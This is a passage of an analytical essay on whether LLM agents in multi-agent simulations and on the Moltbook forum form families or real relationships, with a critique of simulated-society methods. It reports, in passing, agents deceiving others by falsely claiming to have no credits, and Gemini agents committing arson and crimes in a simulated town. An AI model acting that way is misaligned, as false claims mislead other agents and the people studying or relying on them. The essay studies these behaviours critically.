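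Kade's crimes are a better example of behaviour that depended on the other agents. It committed none in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as a change in Kade's norms under its neighbours' influence. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, as these were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions.

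### Mira and Flora

According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Flora and Mira, two agents running on Gemini, labelled each other romantic partners and set fire to the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, describes them as allies who took power together and fell out after the fires. Emergence AI mentions a breakdown in "governance and relationship stability", after which Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, describing this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

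The account of a romance is based on a label that each agent seems to have chosen for the other. Akkil and colleagues confirm that the label was available, but they discuss the pair mainly as the agents who committed 216 of the 237 crimes listed for the mixed town.

This relationship is more likely than the one with the sister on Moltbook to have affected what the agents did. The town had a third Gemini agent, Anchor, whose job as conflict mediator called for confrontation. Anchor broke the rules in 0.6 per cent of its actions, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mira and 7.8 per cent for Flora, so running on Gemini doesn't by itself explain the pair's behaviour. Their partnership might explain it, but so might their job descriptions, since Flora's included an instruction to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". The company has released its logs, so a researcher could check whether the fires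 began before or after the two declared their relationship, and whether either gave the other more credits than it gave anyone else.

Nobody told Mira to choose Flora or any other partner, but every agent's prompt included the instruction "USE PHYSICAL INTERACTIONS: hug, kiss, flirt". The prompt also described such gestures as more memorable than words and listed them among the ways to gain influence. An agent that then declares a romance is acting on that suggestion. The rest of the story could have come from the training text, which includes many stories about couples who turn to crime and end badly. It is unknown whether Gemini agents regularly pair off in this way, because the published accounts describe the couple in only one run.

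### Reproduction, rescue and a public experiment

Unlike agents in *Emergence World*, those in *TERRALINGUA* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, can have offspring. They have different personality traits and limited lifespans, and live on a grid where they search for food, exchange energy and talk. They can also write texts, called artifacts, which other agents can read and change, even after the writer dies. The simulation starts with only agents and basic resources, so the agents have to develop any organisation themselves.

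A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records without intervening. The researchers report cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government and artifacts that later agents built on, with outcomes that varied between runs. The observer learned its categories from human text, as with GPT-4o's list of occupations in Minecraft, so it may readily label a few agents that post rules a government. It should also readily identify a family, but the researchers' summary doesn't mention any.

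The records of who gave energy to whom are better evidence, since they don't depend on the words an observer chooses. If agents regularly fed their own offspring but not others', that would be parental care, whatever the agents called it. The researchers have published their data, so others can look for this pattern.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, simulate dependence without reproduction. Five agents, running on small open models, try to stay active for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions that pay 200, 500 or 800 units of energy for a correct answer, depending on difficulty. Thinking costs energy too:

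C = k · T · S^α

Here T is the number of tokens the model generates, S is its size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is normally 0.5. For an answer of 4,000 tokens, the largest model, with S = 9, therefore uses 180 units of energy, while a model with S = 4 uses 120. An agent that runs out of energy is deactivated and can return only if another agent donates some.

The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times, with the same five sets of jobs. They prompted agents to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version. In the cooperative version, agents began to donate energy to revive others, sometimes giving so much that they were deactivated themselves.

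Neither the prompt nor the rules assigned any particular agent the role of rescuer, although a goal for the whole group makes rescue an obvious thing to try. Rescue may have been a poor way to reach that goal. The larger models used more energy than they earned, while all three smaller ones stayed active in every run of the basic competitive version. If the agents in need of rescue were mostly the large ones in the cooperative version too, reviving them would have reduced the group's total over time. The rescuers might then have been acting more like helpful assistants, or like people in stories who don't leave a friend behind, than like agents maximising the group's total.

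Rescue resembles care in a family only if an agent favors particular agents and keeps helping them over time, while reviving any deactivated agent is closer to an ambulance driver's job.

The AI Village, a public project that the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, is closer to field observation than to any of these experiments. Agents built on different companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat, and the organisers set them goals such as raising money for charity. The goals and models change over time, so nobody can repeat a month of the project with only one thing changed. If one agent repeatedly became the coordinator, its model would be worth testing in a controlled experiment, but the observation alone couldn't separate the effects of the model, the goal and the other agents. The agents also have no children or households to look after.

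### Whether a family could have formed

If a simulation has no children, no helpless members and nothing to inherit, the absence of families in it says little about the model. These are the relevant things that each environment offered, and what the agents are reported to have done with them:

| Simulation | What agents could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid* | Talk, give food, like or dislike each other | Formed friendly and hostile relationships |
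| *Emergence World* | Declare a romance, kiss, give credits, live in a home, vote to create an agent | Formed a couple and planned for a newcomer that never arrived |
| *TERRALINGUA* | Reproduce, give energy, leave artifacts behind | Developed cooperative norms and a division of labour |
| *The Energy Society* | Donate energy to revive a deactivated agent | Revived others when the group shared a goal |

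Ahn and colleagues studied relationships separately, in a four-hour simulation with 50 agents that had different personalities. They scored each agent's feelings about another from 0, for hate, to 10, for love. A devoted sister and a devoted friend would get the same score, so the scores could not be used to identify a family. Minecraft players also can't reproduce, and the prompt for subgoals forbade building, which rules out the most obvious way to set up a home together.

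*Emergence World* came closer. It had homes where agents recharged, though the published accounts don't mention any two agents moving in together. Agents also supported each other with gifts of credits, which averaged 4.44 credits per agent per day in the mixed town, 1.40 in the Gemini town and 0.81 in the Claude town. But every agent started as a competent adult with a profession, so none needed to be raised.

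Akkil and colleagues verified 18 cases in which an agent in the Claude town told others that it had no credits and would shut down, although records showed that it had some. Human families can partly check such claims because their members live together and can see who has eaten. Agents that shared a home and could see each other's balances might have had a reason to prefer housemates, whose claims they could check, over strangers.

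New agents could join only if 70 per cent of the town voted for a proposal to create one. No town gained a member, though the mixed town's agents approved a proposal for a newcomer called Lux and spent several days preparing for its arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's chronicles. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, published a welcome letter titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything".

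The letter to Lux resembled those that expectant parents write to unborn children, but it described Lux's arrival as an improvement in Byzantine fault tolerance, because the number of nodes would rise from three to four. Byzantine fault tolerance is a network's ability to keep working when some of its members fail or give false information. The proposal had given Lux the job of "Metabolic Auditor". The surviving agents were expecting a colleague, which was sensible because Lux would presumably have arrived able to work, like the other agents.

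Family labels can also come from the software. Aivilization's *Friend System*, the documentation for a simulated island, describes a program that assesses how close two agents are and automatically gives some pairs labels such as spouse, sibling or parent and child, which players can't set by hand. An agent may therefore be given a grandparent even though neither agent has had a parent. The labels depend on how the agents interact, but the program classifies that interaction as kinship, so a count of families on the island would mostly reflect how the program assigns labels.

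### Learned scripts and missing conditions

In an environment that did allow families, agents might form them because few subjects appear as often in their models' training text as parents, children and couples. Another plausible view is that human family life depends on conditions such as helpless infants, shared food and property to pass on, and that without these conditions agents would at most use family words.

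*Project Sid* contains a small example that supports the first view. One explorer's subgoal was to find unusual items for "the village's museum collection". The places in the agents' memories included a market, a town hall and a cave, but no museum. The agent had imported both the museum and a job that made sense only if the museum existed. Mira and Flora could be a similar case, since romance gave them nothing that an ordinary alliance couldn't, apart from the influence that the prompt attached to kissing and flirting. If models can import museums and romance, they can probably import families too.

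The museum also shows the weakness of an imported form. An agent can keep collecting for a museum that nobody visits, but a family that exists only in words has nothing to hold it together when one member wants the credits for itself. Ahn and colleagues support the second view when they list their agents' limitations, writing that the agents "lack robust innate drives", such as those for survival and community, that lead to real social development. A human parent gets up at night because the baby is crying and ignoring it is hard to bear. A simulated newcomer that can already work doesn't need such care, and the model has no comparable drive to provide it unless training or the prompt supplies one.

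Conditions that ought to favour mutual support aren't enough to produce it either. The GPT-5-mini town had scarcity, death and a way to share resources, but Huxiu describes its agents as discussing plans for cooperation while nobody did the work of earning credits, and all ten died. Human groups that failed to feed their children left few descendants, so the customs that survived came from groups that succeeded. The town ran only once, for 15 days, so its customs could not be selected in this way.

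*TERRALINGUA* points out that model parameters usually stay fixed in these simulations, so any growth in complexity has to come from changes in the shared environment. Even in a simulation with generations, a habit of feeding offspring couldn't become part of a fixed model, however many generations it helped to survive. It could spread through artifacts, for example if an agent wrote down that newcomers die without help and later agents read the note and acted on it. The custom would then have a history inside the simulation, even though the model had already learned from its training text that parents feed children.

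Ahn and colleagues note that their agents can't show how institutions such as democracy or money would first arise, because the agents run on models trained on human knowledge. The same limit applies to families. An experiment can still test what makes agents use that knowledge, and the two views lead to different predictions. If scripts are enough, families should appear even where they serve no purpose, and removing family words from the prompt should make them rarer. If the conditions matter more, agents should care for particular dependants when there are any, whether or not the prompt contains family words, and should stop when the need disappears.

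A simulation like *TERRALINGUA* could test whether agents look after their own offspring by making newcomers unable to gather food for, say, their first hundred steps. The prompts would avoid words such as "child" and "parent" and state only which agent had created which newcomer. If each newcomer got its energy at random from ten adults, its creator would provide about a tenth. If creators provided half in repeated runs, the agents would be looking after their own offspring. The researchers could then let newcomers gather food from the first step. If creators still fed them at the same rate, they would be following a script, or perhaps being generous. A sharp fall would suggest that the newcomers' helplessness had prompted the care.

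## Kinship talk and thin relationships on an AI-only social network

Moltbook brought together far more agents than any of these simulations, and nobody designed it as an experiment. Matt Schlicht created the site, and Meta bought it in March 2026. Agents post, comment and vote on topic pages called submolts. A human owner registers each agent, which usually has its own persona file. The site doesn't assign relatives, so any kinship there can only consist of what agents write to each other and what they do as a result.

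Some of the agents' sociability follows instructions. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and found that agents fetch directions from Moltbook each time they wake, every 30 minutes to four hours. The directions include "upvote generously" and "leave thoughtful comments", and they rank engaging with others above writing new posts.

### Sisters and "my human"

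The agent that posted about its sister used a word that implies a common origin and roughly equal standing. The reply about Islamic jurisprudence drew instead on the idea that a body of rules can decide who is kin. Islamic law partly supports this idea, since it counts children nursed by the same woman as siblings even if they share no parent. But the rule mainly bars them from marrying each other, which is irrelevant to agents on a forum.

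Like the post about Ely and the MacBook, other posts use "sister" for an agent on another computer. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes a thread in which an agent on an entry-level Mac Mini called itself a "fat robochud" and compared itself with a "sister" agent on better hardware. Envy of a more favoured sibling is an old theme in family stories. It may not have suited this agent's situation, because an agent that uses a model in a distant data centre gets much the same answers whichever computer it runs on.

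By the same logic, any two agents that run on the same model could call each other siblings. Astral Codex Ten notes that most agents in the site's first days were the same AI, so this rule would make most of Moltbook one family. Human kinship matters partly because it is selective, and a sister can ask for help that a stranger can't. Calling most agents on the site siblings wouldn't single any of them out for special treatment.

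Two copies of an agent also have no close human parallel. Identical twins are the nearest, but they have separate experiences from birth. If an owner copies an agent's files on a Tuesday, both agents have the same record of Monday. Neither is older, and both have an equal claim to be the agent that was running on Monday.

These are single posts, and it is hard to tell how common such talk was. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) searched the site's early messages for words such as "friend", "partner" and "colleague", but the word lists include no term for a relative.

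Holtz found "my human", the usual Moltbook phrase for an agent's owner, in 9.4 per cent of messages from the first three and a half days. The count seems to include exact duplicates, so a few popular templates may have raised the figure.

In "my human", as in "my boss" or "my sister", the possessive expresses a relation rather than ownership. But "human" names a species, not a role, so the phrase leaves open whether the human is an employer, an owner or a friend. People who run social media accounts for their pets often write as the dog or cat and call the owner "my human", although Holtz considers the phrase without parallel on human social media. The joke works because the pet is the one with an owner, and an agent has an owner too.

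Holtz suggests that the phrase emerged as a cultural norm on the site. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found a simpler origin in Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The phrase appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before a shutdown at the end of January and 4.4 per cent afterwards. Li attributes the fall to the shutdown temporarily disrupting these suggestions. But greetings and personal updates also made up a much smaller share of posts after the shutdown, which may explain as much of the fall.

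### Many comments, few conversations

Holtz collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from 6,159 agents. At least one comment appeared on 94.6 per cent of posts, and half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. At least half of the agents replied to no more than one other agent. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of messages, and seven templates, including advertisements for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1 per cent.

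To measure how often contact went both ways, Holtz drew a tie from one agent to another whenever the first replied to something the second had written. With E ties and M pairs of agents tied in both directions,

reciprocity = 2M ÷ E

The network had 70,145 ties, each recording that one agent had replied to another, and 6,899 pairs of agents had replied to each other. Each of these pairs accounts for two ties, so about one in five ties (0.197) was ever returned.

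Two studies spanning longer periods, Ning Li's and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found even less. *MoltNet* combined ten public datasets covering a month of activity.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Ning Li | 27 January–5 February | 405,707 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |

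A difference in definition probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Holtz counts two agents as a mutual pair if one comments on the other's post and the post's author replies underneath. Li counts them only if each has commented on a post by the other. Holtz's data contain roughly 8,000 replies to comments, enough to account for most of the mutual pairs. Li's data also include four accounts that produced 32 per cent of all comments, almost entirely on 5 February, and few agents are likely to have written back to them.

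Neither Holtz nor Li had a matched human sample. Holtz cites reciprocity of 30 to 70 per cent in some human networks and Li cites 20 to 30 per cent, but these figures come from earlier research on other networks. Reciprocity among strangers in a busy Reddit thread might be much lower.

Holtz's data also cover a very short period. Half of the comments date from 30 January and collection stopped the next morning, so many agents had been activated only a few times since anyone replied to them. The short period is unlikely to be the main reason they seldom responded, because agents in the month-long data had weeks to respond to one another and still rarely did. In the month-long data, 65.6 per cent of posts received no comment, but this is weaker evidence of thin relationships than it seems, because 57.2 per cent of posts were machine-readable entries in a token-trading scheme, which gave other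 agents little reason to reply.

Friendly language on Moltbook did not indicate closer ties. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 122,438 posts from the site's first week or so and found that positive emotion appeared mainly in greetings and welcomes. They interpret it as a way of joining in rather than of forming a bond. The agents may also be following instructions, since the directions they fetch from Moltbook include "Welcome them warmly". Sisters in a human family do almost the reverse, interacting thousands of times but seldom welcoming each other formally.

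### Whether agents influence one another

A relationship with few messages can still matter if it changes what someone does. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes by converting each post into a vector that represents its meaning. For each agent with at least ten posts, they first compared the earlier half with the later half. Most agents changed little, and the busiest changed least. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average post as towards it.

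The researchers then tested whether agents learn from upvotes. From each set of ten consecutive posts by an agent, they took the 30 per cent with the highest scores and the 30 per cent with the lowest, and compared both with the agent's next ten posts:

net progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

Here d is the distance in meaning between the averages of two groups of posts. A positive result means the agent moved towards what others had liked and away from what they hadn't. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores.

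In their third test, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about upvotes, that social rewards draw agents away from their personas. For 9,214 agents, they measured how closely each agent's posts matched its persona description before and after its most upvoted post. Similarity fell for 71 per cent of the agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256.

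But the match between posts and personas was weakening anyway, falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh among agents active for at least a week. Comparing posts before and after almost any date would therefore probably show a fall. The token scheme could also have contributed, since its entries made up 96 per cent of posts on 9 February and resemble almost no agent's persona. The test with shuffled scores is less vulnerable to these problems, so its finding of no effect is more convincing.

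The personas had little influence on the posts from the start. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of posts and comments would pass if paired with a random agent's persona. When paired with the writer's own persona, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments passed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which introduces another dataset, describes the drift as a move "toward broader training-data behavior". The measurements show that agents moved away from their personas, but not what they moved towards.

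Agents sometimes held one another to a standard. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token scheme in communities unrelated to it. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as one about "mint spam" and the lack of "actual conversations". This resembles enforcing a social norm, but an agent can complain about a crowd of strangers without having a relationship with any of them.

Ties are weak partly because agents keep little record of whom they meet. Dube and colleagues found that an agent loses what it reads on the forum after the session unless it writes a note to its memory files. An agent may therefore not recognize a partner it had a friendly exchange with a few hours earlier.

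Dube and colleagues also argue that the forum has little influence even during a session. In the agent they inspected, the persona, instructions, tool descriptions and other fixed text came to about 25,300 tokens, so a typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 1 per cent of the model's input. That comparison probably understates the post's influence, since a one-line question at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer.

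One agent seems to have had a lasting effect on another. Astral Codex Ten describes how Eudaemon_0, a prominent agent, took up the Islamic concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from the agent that sends prayer reminders. Eudaemon_0 mentioned a private conversation between the two and then brought up *ikhlas* constantly. Astral Codex Ten guesses that a messaging app made by Eudaemon_0's owner kept the other agent's messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, the influence lasted because those messages had become part of Eudaemon_0's instructions, which is unlike a friendship between two people who remember each other.

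The averages in the larger studies could easily hide a few such pairs. Those studies also mainly compare what agents write about, and two sisters can be close without writing alike. The rarity of replies is therefore better evidence against close relationships than the lack of change in the agents' posts.

### Distress in human terms

Agents on Moltbook also describe their own condition in the words people use to describe the human one. Dube and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the English part of a collection of 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments. Fear was the most common emotion among non-neutral messages, at 42.6 per cent. When they left out spam, stock phrases and other messages with little content, fear fell to 25.3 per cent and joy became the most common, at 34.1 per cent.

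They then read about 210 of the more substantial posts the classifier had labelled as fear. Only 6.2 per cent concerned a concrete technical risk. The largest group, 19.5 per cent, expressed existential anxiety, and others uncertainty or helplessness. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember".

That agent was right that its memory depends on saved files. Its talk of dying and begging comes from human writing and doesn't fit very well, because a file can last any number of sessions without any begging. Other agents also write as if they had a human past. Astral Codex Ten quotes one that wrote "Rereading Accelerando as an AI is different", which implies that it first read the science-fiction novel before it was an AI.

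Dube and colleagues trace the distress to two sources. OpenClaw's persona file includes the line "Each session you wake up fresh", which presents a technical fact as a personal experience. The model then continues the way people write about death, dependence and memory loss. This explanation is plausible and would also fit the posts about sisters.

However, their evidence comes from comparing one representative agent's files with the posts. They didn't change the files to see what would happen. An experimenter could give one group of agents the original line and another group a plain statement that the program starts each session without the previous conversation. If both groups wrote equally anxious posts, the wording of the file would not be the cause.

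### How much of it people wrote

Humans may have written some of the most human-sounding posts. Fortune reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, gained access that would have let him pose as any agent and edit any post. He said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Wiz found that about 17,000 people had registered the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Two agents that call each other sisters could therefore have the same owner, who might have written both sides of the conversation.

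Ning Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at when they posted. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced, while an owner may prompt it at any moment. For each of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

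CoV = σ ÷ μ

Authors with a CoV below 0.5 counted as autonomous (15.3 per cent) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8 per cent). The rest were unclear.

The limit for autonomy is strict. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time has a CoV of √(1 − p). If it posts half the times it wakes, it scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even if its owner never intervenes.

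Interruptions can also push a regular agent over the upper limit. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that otherwise posts every four hours might have 19 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. Its mean gap would be 7.2 hours with a standard deviation of about 14, giving a CoV of nearly 2. If the calculation includes the shutdown, this agent would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule.

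Li also uses the shutdown as a natural experiment. The restart cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first, as the method would predict. However, the 36.9 per cent figure seems to come from an earlier version of the paper. The revised figure is 54.8 per cent, which makes the contrast smaller.

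The paper also contradicts this account. It reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before their owners re-engaged. But if every key had been cancelled, scheduled agents could not have resumed without their owners. An agent's early return may therefore show only that its owner was attentive, not whether the owner writes its posts.

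Other evidence is inconclusive. In the first version of the paper, Li found that authors who posted at irregular intervals were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers. With more data and a revised measure, Li found no clear link between timing and either the content or the owners' accounts.

Li traced six viral topics, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, to their first posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. On its own, this is weak evidence of human involvement, because Li could classify only four of the six original authors by timing. If 15.3 per cent of authors are autonomous, the probability that four chosen at random include no autonomous author is (1 − 0.153)⁴, or about 0.51. The case for human involvement is stronger where there is other evidence. For example, anti-human posts fell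 from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after the restart.

Claims about relatives weren't among the six topics, so the origin of the sister post is unknown. The agent's owner could have dictated it, but the agent could also have written it without dictation. Astral Codex Ten's writer asked his own agent to take part in the forum, and it produced comments much like the others there.

### Whether a copy gets different treatment

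If "sibling" is more than a word, agents should treat their siblings differently because they are siblings. Feng and colleagues' dataset lists the owner's account for 35.3 per cent of agents, so a researcher could test whether agents with the same owner answer each other more often than agents with different owners. Their owner might have told them to do so, but a controlled experiment can rule that out.

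One suitable experiment is a public goods game. Each of n players starts with e points and puts some number of them, cᵢ, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally, so that player i ends with

payoffᵢ = e − cᵢ + (m ÷ n) · Σⱼ cⱼ

If m is more than 1 but less than n, each point in the pot benefits the group but returns less than a point to the player who contributed it. Players who think only of themselves keep everything, and they all end up with fewer points than if everyone had contributed.

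In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had four models play repeated rounds of such a game, telling them either that they were playing with another AI agent or that they were playing with themselves. Models told they were playing with themselves cooperated more in some settings and less in others. If they simply favoured their own kind, they would have cooperated more in every setting.

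Even a consistent increase would not necessarily mean anything like family loyalty. Suppose a player is certain that its copies will make the same choice it does. If each contributes c, the payoff becomes e + (m − 1)c, which is highest when everyone contributes everything. With 10 points each and m = 1.5, full cooperation leaves each player with 15 points instead of 10. A completely selfish player would therefore cooperate with exact copies of itself. Human sisters can't count on making the same choice, and they help each other for other reasons, including affection, duty and a shared childhood.

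An experimenter could separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of kinship language by varying the two independently in the prompt. Half of the agents would be told that their partner runs on the same model, and half that it runs on a different one. Within each half, the prompt would call the partner either "your sister" or "another agent". If "sister" increased contributions even when the partner ran on a different model, the word itself would be having an effect, probably because of how sisters are described in the model's training text. If only the shared model mattered, the agents would be responding to a copy of themselves, which has no equivalent in human families.

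## Whether simulated societies show interaction or recall

As with an agent's response to the word "sister", it is unclear how much of a simulated society's behaviour comes from the training text. If agents form families or separate neighbourhoods, their interactions may have caused the pattern. But a model trained on text about the experiment, or the theory behind it, can also produce the expected result without those interactions causing it.

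A simulated society can depend on some recall and still show interaction. A model that has read how mothers behave may play one mother well, and several such agents may then form a household that no text describes. The model recalled the roles, but the agents' interaction produced the household. Recall is a problem when it covers the household too, so that each agent does what the familiar outcome requires.

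### A segregation model that agents may have read about

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Residents of two groups live on a grid. Each stays put if enough neighbours belong to its own group and otherwise moves to an empty cell. Even when residents need only three of their eight neighbours to be from their own group, the grid tends to sort itself into large blocks, because every move changes two neighbourhoods and may prompt other residents to move.

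*Eco3S*, a simulation system from 2026, ran a version with language-model agents. *Eco3S* (2026) measures separation with the dissimilarity index

D = ½ Σᵢ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of each group in neighbourhood i, and A and B are the groups' totals. The index is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same mix and 1 if the groups never share one. It rose from 0.29 to 0.74, and *Eco3S* presents this as confirmation that mild preferences can lead to strong segregation.

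Schelling's model is in many textbooks, however, so a language model that plays a resident of one colour on a grid could recognise the setup and move towards its own colour more readily than the threshold requires. The segregation index would rise whether the agents followed the threshold or recalled the expected result. An ordinary program that applies the threshold also produces segregation, which shows that the rule is sufficient but not that these agents followed it. The record of moves would help distinguish the two, because a resident who moved despite having enough similar neighbours wasn't following the rule.

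*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a more restricted design, in which the language model only classifies the neighbours, and ordinary code counts the matches and moves the residents. A model that recognised Schelling's experiment could affect the result only by misclassifying neighbours, which a researcher can check. But the model also contributes very little social behaviour in this design.

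### A dispute about conventions

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised the recall problem about a naming experiment. Agents meet in pairs and each choose a name, such as F or J. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Partners change each round, and eventually the whole population uses one name.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, but they were less good at predicting that everyone would converge. The agents may have been applying descriptions of such games from their training text. They also point out that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names to the last successful one, which favours agreement regardless of what the model learned in training.

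Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that both names earn the same reward, so an agent cannot learn from its training text which one will win. When asked, every model they tested answered as if it were playing a single opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful name, as the models advised, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have agreed.

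The best evidence from Flint Ashery and colleagues compares single agents with groups. Agents that showed no preference between names when tested alone formed populations that favoured some names over others. Small committed minorities could overturn an established name, and some Llama 3.1 70B populations dropped one without that pressure. Agents acting out the lesson that groups agree and then stay agreed would have kept the name in both cases, so these results are a good answer to the charge that the agents recited a known ending. The agents may still have drawn on their training text to choose individual moves, which the team accepts as a natural inference from the prompt.

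Experiments on family roles lack this protection against recall because "mother" and "father", unlike F and J, are not interchangeable labels. The training text contains many descriptions of what each parent does, such as which one gets up at night with a child.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) looks for such problems across the whole field. Its researchers searched four databases and selected 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They judged each study by six principles, whose initials give the name:

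| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and not just to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts give the situation and the possible actions without pushing towards a result | 46.7% |
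| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about human society rest on human data, not only on a theoretical model | 36.1% |

The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. At least 91.1 per cent of the studies broke one or more of the six principles, and only 14 met them all.

To test whether models are unaware of the experiment they are in, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what was being simulated and what result was expected. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a pilot. The researchers conclude that better models are less suitable for repeating known experiments. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers and the two samples may differ.

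Only 17.3 per cent of studies of strategic games passed the unawareness test, compared with 87.5 per cent of studies of open-ended agent societies, the category closest to *Emergence World*. A simulated town has no single famous experiment for its agents to recognise, but they can still follow the plot of a novel, which a test for recognising experiments would miss. None of the ten open-ended studies met the realism principle.

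A model that names an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it plays an agent. The 65.2 per cent therefore measures how often models recognised an experiment, and they could be recalling it much less often when they play agents.

The audit also found that 50.6 per cent of prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. This figure may be somewhat high, because language models judged the prompts, and in an earlier version of the audit they often objected to personality traits that human experts considered necessary.

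### Five experiments run again

The same researchers then repeated five published experiments, changing the features that broke the principles:

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading labels | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
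| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the herd | Agents discussed a question instead of reading how many others chose each answer | Agents switched answers much less, and in some settings the effect vanished |
| Growth of a social network | Newcomers talked to others instead of reading how many friends each had | The pattern held, with a few agents gathering many friends in both designs |

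The results on fake news and message-passing concern steering by the prompt, a different fault from recall. The fake news agents showed confirmation bias because the prompt told them to. The message-passing result is close to a reversal, since agents that had seemed to relay messages faithfully turned out to be following an instruction.

The experiment on friends and enemies is the best evidence of recall. It tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's 1946 theory and a later extension. Three people form a balanced group if they are all friends, if they are all enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. In the original design, each agent read who liked whom. The agents often named Heider's theory in their reasoning and used it to justify their choices.

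It is less clear how much of the fall came from hiding the theory. The researchers attribute 14 points to giving agents varied profiles and 26 points to hiding the theory, but the whole redesign lowered the share by only 26 points. The 26 points may therefore include the 14, which would leave 12 for hiding the theory. The redesign also changed how relationships were measured. A program now inferred friendship or enmity from the tone of what agents wrote, and its mistakes would make some balanced groups look unbalanced.

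The agents still moved towards balance in the redesigned runs. The three agents have six one-way relationships, each positive or negative, which gives 64 possible starting arrangements. If friendship and enmity must be mutual, only 5 of these are balanced, or 7.8 per cent. The redesigned runs started from all 64 equally often, so the balanced share rose from 7.8 per cent to 34.4 per cent.

The experiment on herd behaviour has a related weakness. An agent that must infer others' opinions from a discussion knows less about those opinions than one that reads a count, so it has less reason to follow them, whether or not it recognises the experiment. All the models the researchers report using for these reruns, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are old.

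### Classical models, a real city and real people

Other reruns are more favourable to simulation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a platform that replaced the rules in ten classical models with decisions by language models. The ten include Schelling's model, the spread of rumours and the prisoner's dilemma. Agents received the same information and had the same choices as in the original. For each run, the researchers compared m measured outcomes xⱼ with the averages rⱼ from ten runs of the rule-based program:

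score = 1 − √( (1/m) Σⱼ ((xⱼ − rⱼ)/rⱼ)² )

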